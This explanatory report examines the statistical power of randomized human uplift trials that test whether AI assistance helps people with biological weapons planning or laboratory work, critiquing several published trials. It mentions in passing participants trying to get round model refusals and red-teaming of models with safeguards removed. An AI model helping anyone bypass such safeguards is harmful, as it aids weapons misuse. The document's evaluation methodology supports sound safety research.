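# Statistical power of human uplift trials for biological and cyber misuse risk

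## What an uplift trial measures and what statistical power means

A human uplift trial is an experiment that measures uplift, the change in people's performance caused by access to an AI system. Researchers recruit volunteers, randomly assign them to work with or without AI, give both groups the same task and compare the results. Researchers in education, medicine and software engineering run such trials to test whether AI makes people more productive. In AI safety, the tasks stand in for steps towards a biological weapon or a computer intrusion, and the worry is that the uplift may be large.

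A trial observes a few dozen or a few hundred people, so its result depends partly on who happened to be assigned to which group. Statistical power is the probability that a trial yields a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. A trial with low power can easily miss an effect that matters.

### Why test scores do not settle the question

Developers usually begin with question sets, because these are cheap and quick to repeat. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, for example, has 100 questions on practical laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. For each question, a model earns credit only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 13 openly available models scored between 48% and 61%. The human reference score is 31%, which is above the median for expert biologists who answered questions matched to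 their own specialities.

Scores like these influenced developers' recent decisions to deploy more safety measures, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers released new models with additional safeguards after failing to rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons.

But a test score doesn't measure what a person can do with the AI system, which is what the risk depends on. Laboratory work draws on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and find hard to write down, such as how to keep a cell culture sterile or see that it is unhealthy. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that question sets miss this knowledge, and that a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise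 a wrong answer. Reflection AI similarly cautions that its own virology and molecular biology scores do not show that the model improves a user's experimental performance. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also distinguishes access to information from operational skill, and describes the evidence of uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed.

Even when the whole task is on a screen, users often get worse results with an AI system than it gets alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but the AI systems often scored higher alone than with a novice. On one virology test, Hindustan Times reports scores of 22% for experts, 28% for novices with AI and 55–61% for the latest models alone. Part of the gap between novices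 with AI and the models alone is probably due to the novices having older models, but the comparison by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that novices get less than the models can deliver. Model-only scores could also understate what people can do with AI, because a patient user who questions several models for hours might get more out of them than a single prompt does. Only a trial with people can measure that.

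### The basic trial

Suppose a research institute wants to know whether a chatbot helps beginners complete a laboratory procedure. It first has to decide who counts as a beginner. In their eight-week laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues admitted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Researchers cannot recruit actual attackers, so the volunteers are always stand-ins. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers therefore work with students, professionals or domain experts, whose motives and constraints differ from those of real adversaries. The paper draws on interviews with 16 practitioners about randomized controlled trials of AI assistance.

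Researchers then randomly assign each volunteer to the AI arm or the control arm, usually with equal numbers in each. The control arm can normally use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the AI arm has the same access plus the AI. But some of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed limited the control arm to basic search, and others gave it human experts or alternative software. The estimated uplift is always relative to what the control arm had, so the same chatbot can show a large uplift in one trial and a small one in another.

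The researchers compare the arms on an endpoint, such as whether a participant completes the procedure. The primary endpoint is the one they name in advance as decisive. Registering it publicly before the work starts (pre-registration) keeps them from later choosing whichever outcome looks most striking. Scoring should be blinded, meaning that the assessors do not know which arm produced the work they are scoring. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the participants' samples, and the assessors received samples from both arms mixed together. Participants can rarely be blinded because they know whether they are talking to a chatbot, so some of the measured difference may come from what they expect of AI.

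Random assignment allows researchers to draw a causal conclusion. They can observe a volunteer's result with AI or without it, but not both, so they compare two arms of volunteers. If volunteers chose their own arm, the keener or more skilled might pick the AI, and researchers could not separate the tool's effect from differences between the people. A coin toss is unrelated to any trait of the volunteers, including traits nobody thought to measure, so the arms differ before the task only by luck. Probability theory describes how large those differences are likely to be.

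Randomization allows a fair comparison only while each arm keeps its assigned condition. Control participants can open a chatbot on a private phone, which shrinks the measured difference between arms. A provider can also update a model during the study without notice, and the trial then measures a mixture of two systems.

### Risk difference, risk ratio and odds ratio

The following invented trial has 100 people in each arm.

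| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arm | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Control arm | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the control arm that succeeds, here 20%. The risk difference is the success rate in the AI arm minus the success rate in the control arm, or 40% − 20% = 20 percentage points. The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second, or 40/20 = 2, so success is twice as common with AI. "Risk" is a term from medicine and here means only the probability of the outcome. The odds ratio is the odds of success in the AI arm divided by the odds in the control arm, where odds are successes per failure. The odds are 40/60, or 0.67, in the AI arm and 20/80, or 0.25, in the control arm, so the odds ratio is 2.67.

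Reading an odds ratio of 2.67 as "2.67 times as likely" overstates this result by a third. The odds ratio and risk ratio are close only when success is rare. If 4 of 100 people succeed with AI and 2 of 100 without, the risk ratio is again 2 and the odds ratio is 2.04, but the risk difference is 2 percentage points instead of 20. Because a doubling can represent very different numbers of additional successful people, readers need the base rate to interpret a published ratio.

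### Errors, tests and intervals

Even if the AI had no effect, one arm would usually do somewhat better than the other by chance. A significance test therefore computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no true effect. Researchers fix a significance level beforehand, conventionally 5%, and call the result significant if the p-value does not exceed it.

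A trial can produce a false positive, which is a significant result when there is no effect, or a false negative, which is a non-significant result when an effect exists. The significance level caps the probability of a false positive. Power is 100% minus the probability of a false negative, so a trial with 80% power has a 20% chance of missing a real effect of the stated size. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, observes that the usual limits of 5% for false positives and 20% for false negatives put more weight on avoiding false positives. That suits a regulator who must keep useless drugs off the market. In a misuse trial, a false negative may mean treating a dangerous model as harmless, so it is far from obvious that false negatives should have the looser limit.

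A two-sided test checks for a difference in either direction and splits the 5% significance level between the two. A one-sided test, which Hong and colleagues used, checks only whether the AI arm did better and applies the whole 5% to that direction. It needs fewer people and suits a question about danger, but it cannot establish that AI made people perform worse. That is a real possibility, since some uplift studies in other fields have found no gain from AI access.

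As Gan explains, a non-significant result means either that there is no effect or that the trial failed to detect one, and the test alone is not enough to determine which. A confidence interval is more informative. It is a range calculated by a method that covers the true effect in a stated share of repeated trials, usually 95%. For the invented trial above, the 95% interval for the risk difference runs from about 8 to 32 points. With only 20 people per arm and the same success rates (8 successes against 4), the interval would run from about −8 to 48 points. The result would no longer be significant, but the data would still be compatible with a large uplift. To claim that a trial has excluded a dangerous effect, researchers need to set a limit in advance and show that the interval stays below it, as in non-inferiority testing.

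### How many people a trial needs

For a yes-or-no endpoint and two arms of equal size, the standard approximation is:

n per arm = (z for the significance level + z for power)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate the planners expect in the control arm, and p₂ is the rate they want to be able to detect in the AI arm. The two z values are distances on the bell curve, measured in standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in the measured difference. A one-sided test at 5% requires a measured difference at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. For 80% power, the true difference must be another 0.842 standard errors above that threshold, so that the measured difference falls below the threshold in only one trial in five. The true difference must therefore equal 2.487 standard errors, and the formula gives the n that makes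 the standard error small enough.

The term in brackets is the chance variation in the outcome. A yes-or-no result with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and falls towards zero when nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone succeeds. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018, *Statistical primer*).

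Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes 62 people per arm. The z values give 2.487² = 6.18, the variances in the two arms add up to 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, and the squared difference is 0.04, so the calculation is 6.18 × 0.40 / 0.04. For a rise from 20% to 30%, the variances add up to 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37 and the squared difference is only 0.01, which gives 229 per arm. Akkawi, Nik Mohamed and Md Aris (2020), in *The impact of a multifaceted intervention to reduce potentially inappropriate prescribing*, reached the same 229 for a hospital study that looked for a fall from 30% to 20%, since the formula gives the same result for a rise or a fall. A variant in Hickey and colleagues pools the two rates when setting the significance threshold and gives 64 instead of 62 in the first case. Such small differences are normal among approximations, and exact methods are preferable when the groups are small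 or success is rare.

Stricter standards require more participants. To detect the rise from 20% to 40%, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs 79 participants per arm, and a one-sided test with 90% power needs 86. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a significance level of 0.5% for novel causal claims, at which a two-sided test with 80% power needs 134 per arm. The stricter level is meant to prevent false alarms, but with a fixed number of volunteers it makes missed effects more likely.

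Dropout and control participants who use the AI also raise the required sample size. If a fifth of the participants will drop out at random, the planners must recruit 78 per arm to end with 62. If one control participant in ten secretly uses the AI and succeeds at the AI arm's rate, the control arm's success rate rises from 20% to 22%, the gap between the arms narrows to 18 percentage points, and the trial needs 79 participants per arm instead of 62.

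No formula can determine what difference is worth detecting. Hickey and colleagues insist that clinicians, not the statistician, must make this choice; in a misuse trial, it means judging how much additional capability would be dangerous. Power also has to be calculated before the trial. Gan warns against calculating it afterwards from the observed effect, because the result only restates the p-value.

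When money or laboratory space limits the sample size, planners can solve the formula for the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect the trial would detect with a stated power. The table gives illustrative values for a base rate of 20% and a one-sided test at the 5% level. They come from the same approximation, which is rough for the smallest groups.

| People per arm | Minimum detectable effect at 80% power | Power if the true rise is 20% to 40% | Power if the true rise is 20% to 30% |
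|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 points | 26% | 13% |
| 25 | 32 points | 47% | 21% |
| 55 | 21 points | 76% | 34% |
| 62 | 20 points | 80% | 36% |
| 229 | 10 points | over 99% | 80% |

The row for 55 people per arm is close to current practice. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners, who discussed 16 distinct studies, 15 of them randomized trials with at least two arms. The samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three studies exceeded 1,000. A trial that splits 110 people evenly between two arms is large enough to detect roughly a doubling from 20%, but it would miss a rise from 20% to 30% about two times in three.

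That median covers education, medicine and software as well as security. Six of the 16 studies dealt mainly with biology, and seven aimed at least in part to assess worst-case misuse. The interviewers found the practitioners through personal referrals, and three of the studies will probably never be published, so the sample gives only a rough picture of the field. Some trials used in release decisions are much smaller. Before releasing its Beam model, Reflection AI compared two groups of ten people. Both groups had an AI system, so the trial compared two models and had no control arm without AI.

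### Why significant results from weak trials exaggerate

When a trial with low power does find a significant effect, it tends to overestimate it. Suppose a trial has 25 people per arm and the true success rate rises from 20% to 30%. The standard error of the measured difference is about 12.2 points, so the one-sided test requires a difference of at least 1.645 × 12.2, or about 20 points. The true difference is 10 points, so the trial can reach significance only if chance makes the effect look at least twice as large as it is.

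About one such trial in five will clear the threshold, and under the bell-curve approximation those trials will report an average difference of about 27 points, nearly three times the true difference. The other four in five will average about 6 points, which is too low. The average across all the trials is correct, but readers who hear only about the significant ones will greatly overestimate the effect. With 229 people per arm, the threshold drops below 7 points, so a trial can clear it without overestimating the difference. Most trials do clear it, and those average about 11 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists effect sizes too imprecise or unstable to trust among the consequences of weak statistical evidence, along with false alarms and missed effects.

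The confidence interval gives some protection against an overestimate. If the small trial estimated an effect of 27 points, the interval would run from about 3 to 51, which includes the true effect of 10. But a planner who ignored the interval and sized the next trial to detect a 27-point effect would recruit 35 people per arm, and that trial would have a one-in-four chance of detecting the true effect.

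## Small groups and noisy scores in trials of written attack plans

In some misuse trials, participants write a plan for obtaining or using a biological weapon, and judges score it. Nobody handles a pathogen, so these trials are safer and easier to organise than laboratory trials, and scores can show an improvement even when no plan would succeed. But plans vary a great deal between participants, judges disagree about their quality, and the groups have been small. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) mentions only one earlier comparison between a language model and the internet as aids to such planning, carried out by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation.

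### RAND's twelve teams

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of three researchers to play malign non-state actors. Each team wrote an operational plan for a biological attack in one of four invented scenarios, which ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, and the other two had the internet plus one of two language models from the summer of 2023, which the study calls LLM A and LLM B. Teams were assigned to these conditions at random. They had seven weeks to finish, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

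Four biology experts scored each plan's biological feasibility and four security experts scored its operational feasibility, on a scale where 1 means that a plan has catastrophic flaws and 9 that it has none. The judges first scored the plans separately, then met for two days to hear the reasons behind the lowest and highest scores before giving their final scores. The researchers combined biological and operational feasibility into a viability score using the geometric mean (the square root of the product), which penalises lopsided plans. For example, scores of 5 and 1 give a viability of 2.2, although their ordinary average is 3.

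| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, or 0.22 points less than the four teams without one. A t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages, gave a p-value of 0.64. Mouton and colleagues concluded that these models could not assist with planning a biological attack.

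The standard deviation of the scores in the table (the typical distance of a score from its group's average) is 0.583 among the internet-only teams and 0.995 among the others. The standard error of the difference between the group averages is the square root of 0.583²/4 + 0.995²/8, or 0.457 points. With so few teams, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.25 standard errors on either side of the difference, instead of the usual 1.96. The interval runs from −1.25 to 0.80, so the models may have lowered the average score by more than a point or raised it by up to 0.8.

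Mouton and colleagues estimate that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would require ten times the sample. Both figures look optimistic. The smallest measured difference that would have been significant is about 1.0 (2.25 × 0.457 = 1.03). If the true effect were that large, the measured difference would fall below that threshold about half the time. For 80% power, the true effect would have to be about 1.4 points. With ten times as many teams, the study would have roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a true difference of 0.22. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 33 times the original number of teams, or close to 400.

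So the comparison between the arms is too weak to support the conclusion about capability by itself, but the low scores give that conclusion some independent support. Even at the top of the interval, the average plan written with a model would score about 4.3, and a 4 on the scale means a plan with multiple flaws. The researchers also read the chat logs and found no critical information that gave the teams with a model a meaningful advantage. However, LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of its teams said they went back to ordinary searching. The study tested no models without safeguards, so its result concerns only the help people could get from restricted models, which may be much less than the models were capable of giving.

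Differences between teams were much larger than any effect of the models. Outside the main comparison, three extra teams worked on scenario 3. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and the third was skilled at getting round a model's safeguards. Using LLM B, one of the first two teams scored 1.25, one of the main teams scored 3.24 and the skilled team scored 5.24. The skilled team's score was the highest of all 15, but judging from the logs, this seems to have been due to its careful reading of the academic literature and not to the model. The team also started late, and only four judges scored its plan, without the meeting that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Even allowing for that, teams with the same model and task differed by several points.

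The control arm had four teams, so each plan made up a quarter of its average score. The internet-only team in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan contesting the scenario's premise, and Mouton and colleagues suspect that it underperformed. One more point for that plan would have raised the control average by 0.25, more than the measured difference between the arms.

### Why 36 people can count as 12

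RAND's main comparison involved 36 people but produced only 12 scores. Members of a team share ideas, sources and mistakes, so three people in one team provide less information than three people working alone. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people in a team and ρ is the correlation between two teammates' scores. If each person's score has variance σ², the average of m independent scores has variance σ²/m. If the scores are correlated, each one also varies with the m − 1 others, and the variance rises to σ²/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where the factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of people by the design effect gives the number of independent people who would provide the same information.

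| Correlation within teams of three | Design effect | What 36 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 18 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 12 |

RAND's judges gave each three-person team a single score, so the correlation within a team is 1, the design effect is 3, and the 36 people count as 12 independent observations. Mouton and colleagues correctly analysed the 12 team scores. If they had entered each score three times, once per member, the interval would have run from about −0.7 to 0.3, and the trial would have seemed to exclude a gain of half a point without any additional evidence.

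Researchers may still have good reasons to use teams. Groups carried out some past bioterror attacks, and OpenAI lists testing individuals as a limitation of its study. Teams that combine a strategist, a biologist and someone who knows language models, as RAND suggested, may also produce less variable plans than single authors. But researchers then have to count teams in the sample-size formula and take the standard deviation from earlier teams' scores. If they count people instead, they will overestimate the trial's power.

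### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI had its participants work alone. It recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each cohort to use only the internet and the other half to use the language model GPT-4 as well, which made four groups of about 25 people. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version, and they spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

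Each participant completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The tasks dealt with different agents, so that nobody could combine the answers into one weapon. Participants had up to five hours, and the median expert and the median student each took just over three.

Specialists at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the rubrics. An expert scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which arm had produced it. A second expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader also checked them. OpenAI also recorded how long participants took and how they rated the difficulty.

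Experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students 0.25 points higher. On completeness, experts gained 0.82 points and students 0.41. OpenAI found no clear effect on innovation, time or perceived difficulty. It compared the averages with one-sided t-tests and repeated the analysis with the Mann–Whitney U-test, which uses the rank order of the scores. No difference was significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided at most a mild uplift, but it also took the results as a sign that the unrestricted version may help experts obtain dangerous information.

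The gain in completeness may partly reflect how much participants write down, a possibility OpenAI raises. Language models produce long answers, and people who search the internet do not always write down every detail they find. A rubric that gives points for each detail will therefore favor a participant who pastes in a long list. Blinding the graders doesn't remove this advantage, because they still score what is on the page.

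An average can also hide whether a few people become highly capable, which matters most in misuse. OpenAI therefore counted how many participants scored at least 8 for accuracy on each task. The number was higher with GPT-4 on almost every task, but none of the differences was significant. With groups of 25, such counts can miss large differences. Suppose 2 of 25 people reach the threshold without the model and 6 of 25 with it. The number has tripled, but the one-sided p-value is about 6%, so the result is not significant even before any correction.

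OpenAI reported a possible uplift and RAND reported none, but their data do not conflict. RAND's interval includes a gain of up to 0.8 points with restricted models, and OpenAI's students, who also used a restricted model, gained 0.25. The scales differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but neither trial was precise enough to contradict the other. OpenAI cites its larger sample, its unrestricted model for experts, and its different tasks and rubric as possible explanations for the different findings.

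### Fifty tests and one correction

OpenAI ran a separate test for each combination of five outcomes, five tasks and two cohorts, for a total of 50 tests. If GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each p-value had to be at or below 0.1%.

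A stricter significance threshold makes real effects much harder to detect. With 25 people per group, a single one-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power to detect a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. At the 0.1% level, its power to detect that difference falls to 27%, and the difference must be 1.11 standard deviations for the test to have 80% power. OpenAI would have needed 63 people per group to detect a difference of 0.70 standard deviations with 80% power at the stricter level. It acknowledges that the trial could detect only very large effects.

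The difference in total accuracy was not significant after adjustment for multiple tests. OpenAI states in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so made no adjustment.

The objection to the correction is that it prevents false alarms but misses more real effects, which is the more dangerous error in a misuse trial. Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when outcomes move together, as the accuracy and completeness of the same answer surely do, because 50 related tests offer fewer separate chances of a false alarm than 50 unrelated ones. Total accuracy is also the plainest summary of what the trial set out to measure, so nobody had to search through obscure outcomes to find it. OpenAI accepts much of this, writing that false negatives may be far worse than false positives in evaluations of model risk, and that many statistical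 methods are designed to prevent false positives.

One argument for the correction is that OpenAI's account lists five outcomes and names none of them as primary. Singling out total accuracy afterwards, because it is significant, reintroduces the problem that the correction was meant to solve. Dropping the correction and keeping the 50 tests would not help either. A developer that did so for every new model would find at least one significant result nearly every time, even for harmless models, and would soon learn to ignore such results.

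Both arguments are reasonable, and one change in design would address both. If the researchers name total accuracy as the primary endpoint before the trial, they can test it at the full 5% level and treat the other 49 comparisons as exploratory. Holm's method, a common and less strict alternative to Bonferroni, would not have made OpenAI's result significant. It tests the smallest p-value against the same 0.1% threshold and relaxes the threshold only for later ones, so if no result passes Bonferroni, none passes Holm.

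The size of the estimate is more informative here than whether it is statistically significant. If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, the standard error must have been at most 0.52 for the gain to be significant in one uncorrected one-sided test with 25 people per group. The 95% interval would then be no wider than −0.2 to 1.9 points. With or without corrections, the data would be compatible with almost no effect and might be compatible with a gain of nearly two points out of ten.

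The trial by Mouton and colleagues had a smaller version of the same problem. Teams with LLM A scored 0.88 points higher than the internet-only teams on operational feasibility (p = 0.14), but 0.50 points lower on biological feasibility. The researchers pointed out that testing two models on two kinds of feasibility gave the AI teams four chances to come out ahead. The AI teams did so once, which could easily be luck.

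### Ten people per group, and the judges

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used planning trials in its release decisions. It describes several in which participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon, either with basic internet resources alone or with Claude as well. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the trial for the Claude 4 models had groups of eight to ten people, whom Anthropic contracted through Sepal AI and Mercor. The group with Claude used a version with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric of the key steps.

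This trial was one of several tests behind Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. The *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which reports the company's safety tests, states that Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the level of help at which its policy requires this stricter protection.

When the endpoint is an average score, the minimum detectable effect is:

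minimum detectable effect = (z for the significance level + z for power) × SD × √(2/n)

With a one-sided test at 5%, the smallest difference a trial can detect with 80% power is about 2.487 × SD × √(2/n), where SD is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of people per arm. If plans are scored out of 100 and the standard deviation is 20 points, that difference is about 22 points with 10 people per arm and 25 points with eight. A stricter calculation that allows for the small groups adds about a point to each. A trial of this size will usually detect a rise from 25 to 50 points but miss a rise from 25 to 35. Detecting that 10-point rise with 80% power would take 50 people per arm.

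The standard deviation in the formula includes disagreement between judges. Suppose the true quality of the plans varies with a standard deviation of 16 points, and a single judge's score typically misses the true quality by 12 points in either direction. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(16² + 12²) = 20. If two judges score each plan independently and the researchers average the results, the judges' share of the variance halves, and the minimum detectable effect with 10 people per arm falls from 22 points to 20. It falls to 19 with four judges and would be 18 with perfect judging. Doubling the number of participants and keeping one judge lowers it to 16. Adding judges helps less in this example because most of the variance comes from differences in the plans' true quality, which better judging cannot reduce.

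Averaging works only if the judges' errors are independent. In OpenAI's trial, the second expert confirmed the score the first had given, which helps catch mistakes but does not provide a second independent measurement. RAND's judges settled their final scores after two days of discussion. Discussion can correct misunderstandings, but a persuasive judge may also move all the others in the wrong direction. If the rubric rewards the wrong things, every judge who follows it will make the same error.

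The rubric also affects the spread of scores. If a participant missed an early step in a section, OpenAI's graders gave no credit for the later steps, because the early failure would have made them impossible. This is realistic, but it adds noise because two participants with nearly the same knowledge can get very different scores.

Readers can judge this noise only if developers publish it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard under which developers would state how closely human graders agreed, how uncertain the results are and which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. The standard covers question sets, but many of its requirements apply equally to trials with people. McCaslin and colleagues cite Anthropic's planning trial for Claude 4 as a valuable kind of test that may be less useful if outsiders cannot scrutinise the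 method. Paskov and colleagues also cite Anthropic as a developer that omits key methodological details for safety reasons. Withholding the tasks and the rubric is sensible, but publishing a standard deviation or a measure of agreement between graders seems unlikely to help an attacker.

### Why a ratio of two averages is so uncertain

A developer can report the result of a planning trial as the average score in the AI arm divided by the average score in the control arm, and can set its threshold as a ratio too. The ratio is easy to communicate, but in small trials it is much less certain than it looks.

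One example is a virology uplift trial of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic tested in 2026. *Section 2*, an online summary of the risk evaluations in the model's system card, reports average scores ranging from 0.27 in the control arm to 0.68 with an agentic version of the model, which can carry out several steps of work by itself. The higher average is 2.5 times the lower.

To see how precise such a ratio would be, assume 10 people per arm and a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100 (illustrative values, not the card's). The standard error of each average is 20/√10, or 6.3 points, which is 9.3% of the higher average (68) and 23.4% of the lower one (27). These relative errors combine as √(0.093² + 0.234²) = 0.252, which is approximately the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.494, and e^0.494 is 1.64. Dividing and multiplying the ratio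 of 2.52 by 1.64 gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 4.1. Fieller's method, which is more accurate when the lower average is uncertain, gives 1.6 to 4.7.

The existence of an effect is not in doubt in this example. The difference of 41 points has an interval from about 23 to 59, far above zero. But suppose the developer had decided that a threefold ratio was the limit. The estimate of 2.5 is below the limit, while the interval extends well above it. A smaller standard deviation of 13 points would still leave an interval from 1.8 to 3.5. With a standard deviation of 20 and a measured ratio of exactly 2.5, the trial would need about 80 people per arm before the upper end of the interval fell below 3. A developer that compares only the estimate with its threshold would be treating the model as safe on evidence that cannot tell a ratio of 2 from a ratio of 4. (How to set a tolerable limit and test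 against it is a matter for a later section.)

The control average accounts for 86% of the variance in the calculation above, because an error of a few points changes the ratio more when the average is 27 than when it is 68. If the control average were one standard error lower, at 20.7 points, the ratio would be 3.3. If it were one standard error higher, at 33.3 points, the ratio would be 2.0. A few capable or careless people in the control arm can therefore determine whether the model falls above or below a threshold.

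Ratios of scores also have a ceiling. If the control arm averages 27 out of 100, even perfect plans in the AI arm would give a ratio of only 3.7. A trial scored this way can reach a threshold of fivefold uplift only if the control average is 20 or lower. The ratio also depends on how many points the rubric gives for easy steps. If the judges added 10 points to every plan for steps that everyone gets right, averages of 27 and 68 would become 37 and 78, and the ratio would drop from 2.5 to 2.1 while the difference stayed at 41 points.

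A ratio of scores also doesn't translate into a ratio of successful attacks. According to *Section 2*, participants with Mythos Preview still made 4.3 critical failures on average, against 6.6 for those with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. If any one critical failure is enough to stop an attack, a plan that earns two-thirds of the available points could have no chance of working, or it could be one correction away from working. Trials that score laboratory results avoid this ambiguity, but hardly anyone succeeds in them.

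### From planning trials to small expert panels

In its later system cards, Anthropic relies less on the kind of planning trial it used for Claude 4. The Claude Opus 4.5 card lists a virology uplift trial aimed at Anthropic's next safety level, ASL-4, and red-teaming exercises, in which experts probe a model for dangerous abilities. The Claude Opus 4.6 card includes what Anthropic calls a creative biology uplift trial.

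As of summer 2026, Anthropic distinguishes two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon", according to Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1. It reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic associates with novel weapons. The company already treats Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 models, so a trial of whether they help people with basic training would no longer change that decision. The open question is now whether they meet CB-2.

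The published evidence for that threshold consists largely of expert judgement. *Claude Fable 5*, the card that covers Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes the finding that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2 as a "much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic then assessed that Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, so any error in the earlier judgement carries over to the assessment of Opus 5.

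An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably does not reach CB-2 but finds that the decision depends mostly on red teaming by experts and non-experts. The evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The grading was subjective, and Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of these risks. The reviewers want more experts and outside verification.

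Red teaming of this sort has no control arm, so there is no difference between arms to calculate power for, but a small sample still leaves uncertainty. Suppose three experts, drawn at random from everyone with comparable knowledge, all conclude that a model falls short of a threshold. If a share d of all such experts would disagree, the chance of three agreeing verdicts is (1 − d)³, which falls to 5% when d is 63%. Three unanimous verdicts are therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with a majority of such experts disagreeing. With nine unanimous experts, the limit would fall to 28%.

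## Rare success in the wet laboratory

A written plan can score well and still fail in practice, so the direct way to test whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work is to have them do it. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies as rare, and as short or limited to about ten people. Their own trial at Active Site, a research nonprofit, had 153 participants and was the largest of its kind when they published it in February 2026. But only nine participants reached the primary endpoint, so the main comparison is much less precise than readers might expect from the number of participants.

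### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June 26 and August 22, 2025. Participants worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. About four in five were undergraduates, and 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of biology experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm.

Both arms could search the internet, watch videos and read discussion forums, but nobody could post questions or message anyone for help. The AI arm could also use the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before random assignment, so both arms had the same training.

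Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling specified pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and making a harmless virus in cells (virus production). Together they stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

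The primary endpoint was success in all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial, justifies this choice by noting that someone who fails any one of them cannot build a virus. But the tasks used unconnected materials for safety, so participants never carried a product from one task to the next and could reach the endpoint without completing a continuous workflow.

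The assessors, the statistician and the data analysts did not know who was in which arm, and the team finished its analysis plan and code before learning the assignments. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The risk ratio is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), and the risk difference is −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to 6.9). The one-sided p-value is 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would give the AI arm a result at least this good about three times in four.

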